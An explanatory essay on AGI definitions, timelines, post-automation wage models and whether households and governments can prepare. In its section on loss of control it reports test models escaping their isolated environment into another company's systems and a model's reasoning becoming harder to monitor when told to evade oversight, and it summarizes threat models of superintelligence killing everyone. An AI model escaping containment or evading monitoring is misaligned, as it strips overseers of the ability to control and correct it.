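# Whether the general public can be prepared for artificial general intelligence, and what preparation would involve

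## What AGI means, how near it is and what being prepared would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Unlike a chess program, which can only play chess, an AGI could draft contracts, keep accounts and plan experiments. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Neither term implies a body or consciousness.

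Several companies are trying to build AGI. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, in 2010 with a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, as he recalled in a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also says it aims to build AGI. If either company succeeds, the effects will reach people who had no part in the work, because most households live on wages and a large share of those wages is paid for work an AGI could do. Whether these people can do anything useful beforehand depends on what is coming, how soon it will come, and what counts as preparation.

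### Whether AGI is already here

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it qualified as AGI. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him ("I think we're there") and gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. That definition is loose enough for Astra to qualify, since Astra beats most people at mathematics, programming and many other tasks, and the definition doesn't limit how many gaps a system may have. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in comments to the Australian publication Information Age by asking which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools.

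*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI more strictly, as an AI that can match or exceed the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. It scores AI systems using tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. The tests cover ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

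Hendrycks and colleagues scored only those two models, not Astra. Under their scoring, though, Astra's best-known feats would not settle whether it is AGI. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so proving a harder theorem would add nothing to the total. And a model that stored no lasting memories could not get more than 90. Astra can keep notes during a long coding job and search the earlier parts of it, but whether that would count as memory in the psychologists' sense is debatable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of defining AGI, likewise argues that the models of 2025 should be judged against the educated adult's whole profile, so a model with large gaps fails however well it does elsewhere.

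So Astra is AGI, at least in Brockman's judgement, if AGI means being generally smarter than people. It has not been shown to meet the other definition, which requires matching an educated adult in all areas. Others close to the event were less enthusiastic. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs one of the tests Brockman boasted about, said publicly that it was not claiming Astra is AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also allowed that it was "sort of" here.

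Whether a system is called AGI probably matters less to a household than the debate over the term suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say their AGI score does not directly predict automation. A clerk could lose a job to a system that scores 60 but is good at clerical work, or keep the job for years after a system scores 100 because employers are slow to buy the system. An agreed announcement of AGI would therefore be a poor signal for when to start preparing.

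### What AI can do, and how long people think is left

The strongest AI models of late 2026 work as agents. Given a goal, they operate software, write and test programs, and carry a job through many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch page from September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best known bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until a mathematician recently lowered it to 240. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 99.9% with two settings changed from the usual ones. It can also find and exploit previously unknown flaws in well-defended software. It scored lower on tasks closer to office work, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer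 use, at roughly 40 minutes a task, and 40.9% on OpenAI's own set of data science tasks.

Among the people who run the leading companies, forecasts for AGI range from "now" to about 2031. Hassabis's forecast moved earlier during 2026. In May he expected AGI around 2030 and thought 2029 was possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026); at Stanford he said 2030, plus or minus a year. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reported that by October he expected it in two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, projected that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, which points to 2027 or early 2028.

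Differing definitions again explain part of the spread in predicted dates. Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, according to an essay quoted in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Brockman's definition is much less demanding, so the two men may agree about Astra's abilities and still date AGI years apart.

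The forecasters see unreleased work that outsiders do not, which gives their dates some weight, but they also raise money on the strength of what they predict. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds, and he expects to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. Hassabis himself complained at Stanford that some of his peers are far too certain. AGI by 2030 seems a serious possibility, but nobody can promise it. That favours robust measures, meaning steps worth taking in most plausible futures, including one in which AGI comes late.

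### Four futures

The date AGI arrives does not determine what happens afterwards. Preparation that suits one course of events can be useless in another, so it helps to distinguish four scenarios.

In one scenario, capable AI exists but spreads slowly through the economy. Firms, courts, hospitals and customers take decades to adopt it, because organisations have to rewrite procedures, settle who is liable for mistakes and win people's trust. Johnson's remark that economic value depends on wages, regulation and how organisations work gives one reason to expect this. People would experience AGI mainly as a series of local job losses and more difficulty finding a new job, though other work would still be available.

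*Fast automation under human control.* The systems do what their owners want, and employers replace a large part of human labour within a few years. Hassabis describes a similar pace when he says AGI will be ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, over a decade instead of a century. Most people could end up poor in this future even if safety engineers did their jobs perfectly, because controlling the systems doesn't determine who owns them or who receives the income.

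An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that decades of technical progress happen in years. Superintelligence could then follow soon after AGI. Whether this acceleration would sustain itself is disputed. In May 2026 Hassabis said that all the leading laboratories were "quite focused" on self-improving systems, but that so far he saw only a soft version, in which coding agents make human engineers more productive. For the public, an intelligence explosion would mainly mean less time to adapt. If a legislature took two years to pass a benefit, the conditions it was designed for would have changed by then.

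*Loss of human control* means that AI systems act on aims that the people responsible for them did not choose, and that those people cannot stop or correct them. There are small precedents for AI systems acting on such aims, but not for people being unable to stop them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that told the model to evade oversight.

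One of these futures can lead into another. The early years of any of them might look like slow spread to the people living through them, and an intelligence explosion could end in either automation that people control or AI that they don't. This is a reason to prepare for more than one future.

### What it means to be prepared

A person or institution is prepared, or ready, for an event if steps already taken would make the outcome better than it would be without those steps. A prepared family may still do badly, and may even do worse than an unprepared family that is lucky.

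For an individual, whatever their job, being prepared means having money and people to fall back on, and understanding AI well enough to make sensible decisions about it, such as whether to trust a familiar voice on the telephone asking for money or a politician's promise about AI and jobs. Workers face the narrower problem of displacement, which means losing a job because the work is no longer needed. Their preparedness depends on their adaptive capacity, the means to cope with that loss. This can differ even between two bookkeepers at the same firm who are replaced in the same week and whose jobs AI can do equally well. If one has savings, experience that a hospital or a builder would also pay for, and a dozen such employers within reach, that bookkeeper is much better prepared than a colleague who has debts and lives in a town with one large office.

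An institution is prepared if it can keep doing its work under strain and change its rules quickly enough to fit new facts, which is close to what emergency planners mean by resilience. An unemployment office that can pay its usual claims but would take a year to handle five times as many is not prepared for fast automation. Hassabis has said that the AI agents of 2026 are "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI. If so, the early results were poor, since Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, caught businesses and governments unawares. He called it a good warning shot.

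OpenAI once had an AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage. According to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, its task was to think about policies that would help both the company and society prepare for AGI. Brundage defined readiness, roughly, as being prepared to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI systems safely, securely and beneficially. When he resigned in October 2024, after more than six years at the company, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, and that the world wasn't either. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial, and that whether everyone was on track to be ready in time was a separate question.

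OpenAI disbanded the team when Brundage left, moving its economic research group under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and splitting the rest among other teams, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. Brundage had objected to growing limits on what he could publish, and thought people were more likely to dismiss warnings about AI's dangers as hype when they came from inside the industry. He later founded and now directs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*.

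Brundage's judgement is good evidence about the laboratories, since he had advised one of them from within. It is weaker evidence about the public, because he defined readiness in terms of developing, deploying and governing AI, which companies and governments do. A nurse or a van driver takes almost no part in that work and could be badly exposed even if their country's laboratories and regulators had done everything he asked, so the public's readiness has to be judged by a different standard.

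### Four tests for a preparation

A measure counts as preparation for AGI if it passes four tests. People often use the term more loosely, for anything from reading the news to buying land.

1. It changes the outcome. In at least one of the four futures, people end up better off than they would have been without it.
2. It has to happen beforehand. If a step works just as well after AGI arrives, waiting is free, and people will know more by then.
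3. Ordinary people can manage it, or someone delivers it to them. Buying a stake in an AI laboratory is out of most people's reach. A public benefit can pass, since the recipient need only qualify for it.
4. It gives more than a positional advantage, which is a gain that helps one person only by putting that person ahead of others. If a hundred people apply for ten jobs and one of them takes a course and gets in, there are still ten jobs and ninety disappointed applicants.

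People most often forget the last test, which is whether a step still works once everybody takes it. A step that fails this test may still make sense for one person, but it cannot be an answer for the general public.

An emergency fund, meaning cash that a household sets aside for a sudden loss of income, is an easy case of preparation. Suppose a family spends $3,000 a month and has saved $9,000 when the main earner loses a job and takes five months to find another. The fund changes the outcome by reducing what the family must find from benefits, relatives or a credit card from $15,000 to $6,000. The family has to save before the job loss, because it can't put aside part of a wage that has stopped, and lenders are wary of people who have just lost their income. The gain isn't positional either, since the family's $9,000 takes nothing from the neighbours, and the family's landlord and grocer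 still get paid.

The fund's greatest weakness is its reach, because a household that spends everything it earns on rent and food cannot build one. Somebody else would have to provide the money. The fund helps most if AGI spreads slowly and people who lose their jobs can find new ones. Under fast automation it may cover three months of expenses and then run out with no job in sight, and if people lose control of AI it may not help at all. It is still a robust measure, because the money is just as useful for an illness or a broken boiler if AGI is decades away.

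## Preparing for the arrival of AGI and preparing for the economy after it

An emergency fund runs out under fast automation because it is meant to last only until the next job. Most help for people who lose work has the same limit. A retraining course or a few months of unemployment pay is useful only if the person can then find work at a decent wage. That is reasonable to expect during the *transition*, the years in which AI takes over work while most people still live on wages, but not in a *post-AGI economy*, in which machines can do nearly all paid work and wages no longer support most people.

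A bookkeeper whose firm replaces its accounts department with an AI system during the transition to AGI needs money for a few months and a way into other work, perhaps at a hospital. But if the hospital and every other employer within reach can use a machine to do the work for less than a person can live on, retraining won't lead to a job, and the bookkeeper needs an income from another source.

Korinek and Juelfs (2022) separated the two tasks similarly in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*. They would build on existing social insurance while wages still make up a substantial part of income. Once labour is economically redundant, by which they mean that a machine can replace a worker for less than the worker needs to survive, they would rely on widely shared ownership of capital or on a basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

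People in different jobs would reach that point at different times, translators perhaps years before plumbers, and possibly nobody ever will. Whether and when they do depends on what happens to the price of human work as machine work gets cheaper.

### How machines change what work is worth

Economists usually model automation task by task. For example, a home inspector visits a house and then writes a report. A machine that writes reports is a *substitute* for the inspector's writing, since the firm can use one instead of the other. It is a *complement* to the visits, because each visit is worth more when the report costs less to produce.

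Complementarity can raise pay a great deal. Suppose 100 people each work one hour, and an inspection takes an hour of visiting and an hour of writing the report. Customers pay $60 per inspection, so the group completes 50 inspections and earns $3,000, or $30 per person. If a machine can write each report for $4, all 100 people can make visits, and they complete 100 inspections worth $6,000. The reports cost $400, which leaves $5,600 for wages, or $56 per person. Pay nearly doubles, even though the *labour share*, the part of income that goes to people for their work, falls from 100% to 93%.

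This arithmetic works only if the report writers can do visits and customers want twice as many inspections at the old price, and meeting those conditions is the hard part of the transition. A writer who can't climb into a loft, or who lives where nobody is buying a house, gets none of the $56.

Firms give a task to a machine when it gets more done per dollar than a worker. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) expresses this by comparing the machine's output divided by its rental price with the worker's output divided by the wage. A firm may therefore give a task to a worker even when a machine is better at it. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a model of how firms combine people and machines, also finds that people can stay employed even if AI is more productive at every task, as long as they are cheap enough by comparison. In one of its examples, dividing the work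 between people and AI is cheapest whenever the human wage is between half and ten times the machine's rental cost.

This is reassuring about employment but much less so about pay. Korinek and Juelfs explain that the cost of having a machine do a job caps the wage for that job. If a machine can do an hour's work for $20, an employer who keeps paying $30 will lose customers to one who doesn't. Long contracts, licensing rules and slow purchasing departments can hold a wage above the cap for a while, though probably not for long where firms compete.

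In the past, workers escaped the ceiling on wages by moving to tasks that machines couldn't do, and new technology kept creating such tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that this would continue. They argue that new jobs recombine small tasks that already existed. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI models, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before AI models existed. A new job therefore protects wages only if machines still can't do some of its tasks. Once AGI can do all of them, firms can automate a new job from its first day.

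### An example with machine work at $40, $4 and $0.40

Suppose now that machines can do every task. An island has a fixed amount of land and 100 workers, each of whom works one hour. All the numbers are invented, and a dollar always buys the same quantity of goods. Total output is $600 times the square root of the hours worked, whether people or machines work them. Each extra hour adds less than the one before because the land gets crowded. With 100 hours of work, output is $6,000. One more hour would add about $30, so employers pay that much per hour.

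If an hour of machine work costs $40, nobody buys it. At $4, employers keep buying hours until one more would add only $4 of value, which happens at 5,625 hours. Nobody will then pay a person more than $4 an hour. At $0.40, employers buy 562,500 hours of machine work.

| Cost of machine work equal to one human hour | Hourly wage | Total output | Total wages | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
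| $40 | $30 | $6,000 | $3,000 | 50% |
| $4 | $4 | $45,000 | $400 | 0.9% |
| $0.40 | $0.40 | $450,000 | $40 | 0.01% |

Output rises 75-fold while the wage falls by almost 99%. A worker's pay for a 160-hour month would fall from $4,800 to $640 and then to $64. If food and shelter cost $600 a month, labour becomes redundant in Korinek and Juelfs's sense when the price of machine work falls below $3.75 an hour.

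The rest of the income goes to owners. Under this formula landowners always receive half of output, so at a wage of $4 the land brings in $22,500. If the 100 workers owned the land equally, each would get $225 from it and $4 from the job. The island has no shortage of goods, so whether its workers are poor depends almost entirely on what they own.

The fall in what wages can buy depends on goods needing land as well as labor, though. If goods needed only labor, cheaper labor would make them cheaper too, and a $4 wage might buy as much as the $30 wage once did.

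### What people earn once machines can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out the case without land. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, starts from two premises. Some finite amount of compute, meaning computing power, can do any kind of work, and the supply of compute grows without limit. Some work is a *bottleneck*, such as producing food or energy, because the economy can't keep growing unless that work expands. Other work is *supplementary*, such as hospitality or the arts, and growth can continue without more of it. Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

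output = A × (compute + the compute needed to reproduce all human work)

where A is what one more unit of compute adds to output.

A worker's labour is then worth the compute it saves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reproducing an hour of a nurse's work takes 50 units of compute, each of which could produce 60 cents' worth of something else. The nurse would earn $30 an hour. People who do supplementary work earn less than the compute cost of replacing them, since otherwise machines would do that work too. As compute grows, the nurse still earns $30 an hour while output keeps rising, so labour's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Eight billion brains would together perform fewer than 10²⁸, while computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴.

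In this model, however, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, at the old wages. If markets are competitive, doing so cannot raise total output, so the workers must already earn at least that much outside the zone.

The argument fails if anything besides compute and human skill is scarce. On the island, workers who set up their own zone would need land, and the owners of machine-run farms could outbid them for it. Restrepo concedes the point, but replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and that combined wages and land rents would still rise. On the island, the total does rise, from $6,000 to $22,900 when machine work costs $4, but tenants receive none of the land rents, so the increase may not help them.

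*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a published comment on Restrepo's chapter, points out that the chapter compares full automation with no automation. Today's economy is already partly automated, and it is unclear whether workers would gain from automating the rest. The comment cites evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Restrepo's guarantee also covers workers only as a group, so some could lose heavily even if the group as a whole did not.

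### How wages could rise before they collapse

Korinek and Suh model the transition to AGI rather than the end state. They rank tasks by complexity, roughly the compute a machine needs to do each one, and assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially. They also assume that tasks are complements, that a machine is exactly as productive as a person at any task it can do, and that one representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital.

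Automating a task has two effects on wages. It raises output, which pulls wages up, and it pushes people into the tasks that remain, which drags wages down. Investment in more machines helps workers by making labour scarce again. Labour loses its scarcity when the fraction of tasks that machines can do reaches

K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. If there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that point is ten elevenths, or about 91%. In one such illustration wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. Good wage growth during the transition would therefore be no sign that the danger had passed, and might even come just before the worst of it.

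Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

- **Business as usual.** Human work has no most complex task, and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise roughly in step.
- **Baseline AGI.** Machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while output growth settles at 18% a year.
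- **Aggressive AGI.** Full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three.
- **A bout of automation.** Machines rapidly take over a large part of the work, but a long tail of tasks remains that only people can do. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around year nine, when investment has caught up.

The last scenario is hard to plan for because the collapse in wages would be temporary but would look like the start of a post-AGI economy. If a government closed its job centres in year five, it would have to reopen them in year nine.

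These scenarios do not predict when AGI will arrive, since the five and 20 years come from a range that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave in 2023. They also leave out the distribution of income because they use a single household. That household owns all the machines, so it gets richer even as its wages collapse, while a family that owns only a car would not.

### Higher pay from a smaller share

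Several models from 2026 give more favourable results for wages in economies where people still do much of the work. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from the fact that the average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour. In an invented example, the labour share falls from 60% to 57% while output per hour rises from $50 to $60, so the average wage rises from $30 to $34.20. Using data from the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, they estimate that a smaller labour share would raise the average wage in all twelve. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in the labour share.

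Those estimates come from economies in which labour received more than half of income in most years, so they are weak evidence about an economy in which labour receives almost nothing. Autor and Kausik also assume competition. They expect wages to fall along with the labour share if it falls because companies have gained market power.

The economic gains from AI may also be small. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI in an ageing population and finds that a 10% increase in the stock of AI raises output by about 1.4% and wages by about 0.35%, while lowering the labour share of income by about 1%.

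AI can raise average income while lowering some workers' pay. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers into three groups. Pay falls for workers AI can replace, such as customer service staff. It keeps pace with the economy for workers such as nurses, whom AI neither replaces nor needs to build it, and rises faster than the economy for the engineers who build AI. Because total output grows, taxing the engineers' gains and sharing the revenue could leave all three groups better off than before. If one company had a monopoly on AI, it would charge more for it, so adoption would slow and replaceable workers would lose less, but there would also be less to share out.

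Average pay can also mislead. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models a job as a bundle of core tasks, and a worker keeps the job as long as at least one of those tasks needs a human. As automation advances in this model, whole jobs disappear, but pay in the surviving jobs can hold steady or rise. Total labour income could therefore shrink without the average wage falling. The number of people with jobs and the total wages they earn would be better signs that the post-AGI economy is arriving.

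In Edhan and Hellman's model, total labour income can stay substantial even as automation nears completion, provided that AI makes people productive enough at the tasks that still need them and the economy expands enough. That depends on some tasks continuing to need people, which may not hold once AGI arrives.

### What could keep people in demand

One objection to the idea of a post-AGI economy is that production has bottlenecks, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links. If every task is essential, the scarcest one limits output, however cheap the others become. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. When Jones and Tonetti simulated AI as a continuation of past automation, economic growth reached only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assumed the whole economy would automate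 as fast as the computer industry has, growth exploded, but not until around 2060. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year. They call this step heroic, so the dates deserve little weight, but the bottleneck argument is more convincing.

Whether a bottleneck protects workers depends on what is scarce. Workers will be well paid if the scarce thing is something only they can do, but if it is land or minerals, the owners gain instead. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earths as a possible limit on growth. Korinek and Suh tested a case in which a fixed resource of this kind earns 10% of income. Wages peaked after about ten years, and labour stopped being scarce after 25, even though there were always some tasks that only people could do.

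Another objection is that customers will still want humans to do some jobs. Thompson and colleagues cite athletes, since few people want to watch a machine struggle. Korinek and Juelfs describe "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, which people may reserve for humans even when a machine could do them better. In Korinek and Suh's model, enough such jobs would keep wages growing. Restrepo is sceptical, and asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the world's best therapists and was available at any hour.

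Some people surely would insist on having humans do certain jobs, but a country that wants human judges does not want millions of them. It could create more demand for human workers by forbidding machines to do certain work. Korinek and Suh calculate that slowing automation in this way, starting around year 14 of their baseline AGI scenario, would keep wages growing exponentially. The country would lose little output at first, but would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had.

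Adoption may also be slow. Thompson and colleagues note that many tasks would still cost far more to do with AI than with people, and that chips no longer improve as quickly as they used to. They cite an estimate that people would remain worth hiring for decades for some tasks that computer vision can already do, even if automation costs halved every year. Costs that halve every year fall about a thousandfold in a decade, so this can be true only where automation starts out vastly more expensive than human labour. Edhan and Hellman describe how a lack of investment could also slow automation. Workers' savings help to pay for the machines, so if automation cuts wages too quickly, investment can fall short until income from the machines is large enough to replace those savings.

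The reason for the delay affects how people experience it. In Restrepo's model, if compute is scarce, machines take over work gradually and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, each breakthrough spreads immediately and some workers' pay drops suddenly. Real economies would probably have some of both.

The transition will probably be long because adoption is slow, and some paid work will probably survive it because people will still want some services from humans. But most people might not be able to live on wages once machines can do nearly everything more cheaply. Preparing for that economy is therefore a separate task from preparing for AGI's arrival, and some of it has to start early. It is easier for people and governments to build up stakes in companies while there are still wages to save and tax.

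### Which measures suit which period

Shared ownership here means something such as a public fund that holds company shares and pays everyone a dividend. It gives people an income from machines, but a new fund pays little, so it can't do much for someone who loses a job in its first year. It also matters where the companies are based. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) treats much of the profit from AI as a licence fee that leaves any country that imports the technology. Shares in local firms would not capture that money.

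Tax reform is part of preparing for both periods because governments pay for most other measures out of taxes on wages. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) argues that the main burden of taxation will have to shift away from labour, and that taxing the resources AGI systems accumulate may become desirable in the longer run.

| Measure | When it helps | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
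| Retraining for work that machines can't yet do cheaply | Transition | It leads to a decent wage only while employers still need people for that work. |
| Retraining for work that machines are about to take over | Neither | The wage ceiling falls before the course has paid for itself. |
| Unemployment insurance | Transition | Payments that last for months are enough only if there is another job to find. |
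| Cash savings | Transition | They fill a gap in wages but can't replace wages for good. |
| Savings invested in shares or land | Both | The owner can sell them in an emergency or live partly on the income, if the holding is large enough. |
| Shared ownership | Afterwards | It pays people out of what machines earn, once the fund has had time to grow. |
| Tax reform | Both | Public support needs money in either period, and wages will supply less of it. |

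## Whether preparation is possible at all

Sorting measures by period assumes that preparing for AGI makes sense, which some people who take AGI seriously doubt. They argue that nobody can foresee what AGI will do, that the public can't influence the outcome, or that talk of preparing gets in the way of preventing or slowing the technology. Each argument rules out some kinds of preparation, but not all.

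### The argument from ignorance

If people can prepare only for what they can foresee, and nobody can foresee what AGI will do, then preparing for AGI is guesswork.

There is a good case for the second premise. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the science, technology and politics of 1925 to 2025 packed into the ten years after 1925. They think even a determined forecaster would not have come close to predicting many of the major developments.

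David Collingridge described a related problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can steer it easily but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, firms and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Early choices about the internet, for example, still shape it. Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for most of what their users post, dates from 1996, before the big social networks existed.

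The best reply is that the first premise is false. A hospital's backup generator works whether a storm or a burnt-out transformer cut the power, so the hospital only needed to foresee that it might lose electricity. A family can save without knowing what will stop its wages. It is much easier to list what people might lack after a shock than to list the possible shocks. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that governments could improve their decision-making in general, which would leave them better prepared even for problems nobody has thought of.

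Collingridge's dilemma is also about steering a technology, while much preparation is about the people it affects. A government can enlarge its unemployment office without a view on how companies should build AI. Collingridge advised those who do want to steer a technology to choose options that are easy to reverse.

The argument does count against detailed plans, because ignorance weakens the case for any measure that depends heavily on one forecast. A government that committed in 2023 to ten years of training prompt engineers would have been betting that AI models wouldn't soon write good prompts themselves.

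### The argument from irrelevance

Someone could accept all this and still think that the public's preparations don't matter:

1. How AGI turns out depends on whether the AI is safe and on what a few companies and governments do with it.
2. Ordinary people's preparations affect neither.
3. If AGI turns out badly, preparations won't help, and if it turns out well, nobody will need them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold a bleak version of the first premise. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position that both men helped to write, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. It argues that AI won't stop improving at the human level, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, and that these will very likely be the wrong ones. On the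 podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described very capable systems rearranging the world for their own purposes, so that "we die as a side effect", an outcome against which an emergency fund would be no use.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, estimates in his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that smarter-than-human AI has about a 50% chance of killing everyone. He thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide whether this happens. The figure is a rough one, reflecting several basic disputes about AI that he expects to stay open until it is too late to change course. One difficulty, which he discussed in a podcast interview with Reed, is that the evidence on safety so far comes from models still below human level in important respects.

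But Irving's estimate of a 50% chance that everyone dies also leaves a 50% chance of survival. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a column about whether to bother with a pension, points out that a 10% risk leaves an almost 90% chance of survival. A measure that is useless if everyone dies loses expected value in proportion to the chance of that happening, so Irving's estimate would cut the value of preparing by about half. Measures that help early would lose less. For example, an emergency fund might be useful next spring, while a pension due in 2055 has to outlast the whole period of danger.

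The other half of the third premise is also doubtful, because fast automation could leave most people poor even if the AI were perfectly safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly reject the "all or nothing" view because, they argue, many serious problems would remain even if engineers solved the safety problem.

The second premise is true of a household but much less true of an electorate. Bensinger and colleagues complain that AI's rapid progress has caught "governments and the voting public flat-footed", and they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. Irving made his case to a magazine's general readers. Both appeals would have little point if public opinion had no effect.

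Some people reject the danger of extinction altogether. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls it a story that the AI industry has imposed. If Ball is right, the argument from irrelevance loses its most frightening support, though a few companies could still have most of the influence over how AGI turns out. If Ball is wrong, no household can protect itself from a hostile superintelligence, and useful preparation means preventing anyone from building one.

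### The argument from substitution

Some critics think that talk of adapting to AGI is harmful because it makes AGI sound inevitable, and people who think something is inevitable put less effort into preventing or slowing it. If preventing or slowing AGI would do more good than adapting to it, preparation could leave the public worse off.

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of promoting the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep people safe from it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, wrote in January 2026 that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects even to calling AI "normal", which she treats as a rhetorical move. An opinion piece in Scientific American argues that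 present efforts to make AI safe won't be enough, and that development has to stop first.

Protective measures can encourage risk-taking. When a town builds a levee, people put up houses behind it, and a flood that tops the levee then does more damage. Income protection might similarly make politicians more willing to let AI companies rush development.

But preparing for something doesn't imply that it will happen. People who fit smoke alarms still try to prevent fires. Describing the harm people would have to adapt to can also give them a reason to prevent it. By September 2026 Amodei was himself calling for slower progress, in an essay that lists serious economic disruption among the risks of AI. One executive's change of emphasis is weak evidence about the public, and polls on slowing AI are better evidence.

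The two aims do compete when the same people have to work on both. A legislature that spends its spring session on unemployment benefits may not have time for AI safety. Some measures could also give the public a financial interest in faster AI development. A public fund with shares in AI companies, for example, would give voters a reason to oppose a slowdown that lowered their dividend. Household savings in a bank account create no such conflict, so the objection has to be weighed separately for each measure.

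### Why MacAskill and Moorhouse would start now

MacAskill and Moorhouse think preparation is urgent because AI could soon speed up research enormously. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the AI equivalent grows about 25-fold. This is because each year the cost of running a model of a given ability falls roughly tenfold and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold.

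That growth matters little while AI does a small part of the world's research. Once AI matches the combined effort of human researchers, which they consider fairly likely within a decade or two, it drives the total. Progress wouldn't rise in proportion, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. After allowing for both, they calculate that a century of technological progress in ten years would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows only fivefold a year after it matches that of humans, but over ten years that still multiplies it by

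5¹⁰ ≈ 10,000,000

The obvious weakness is that research needs experiments and equipment as well as thought. A drug trial takes years however clever its designers are. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a wide margin. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless people agree to slow down.

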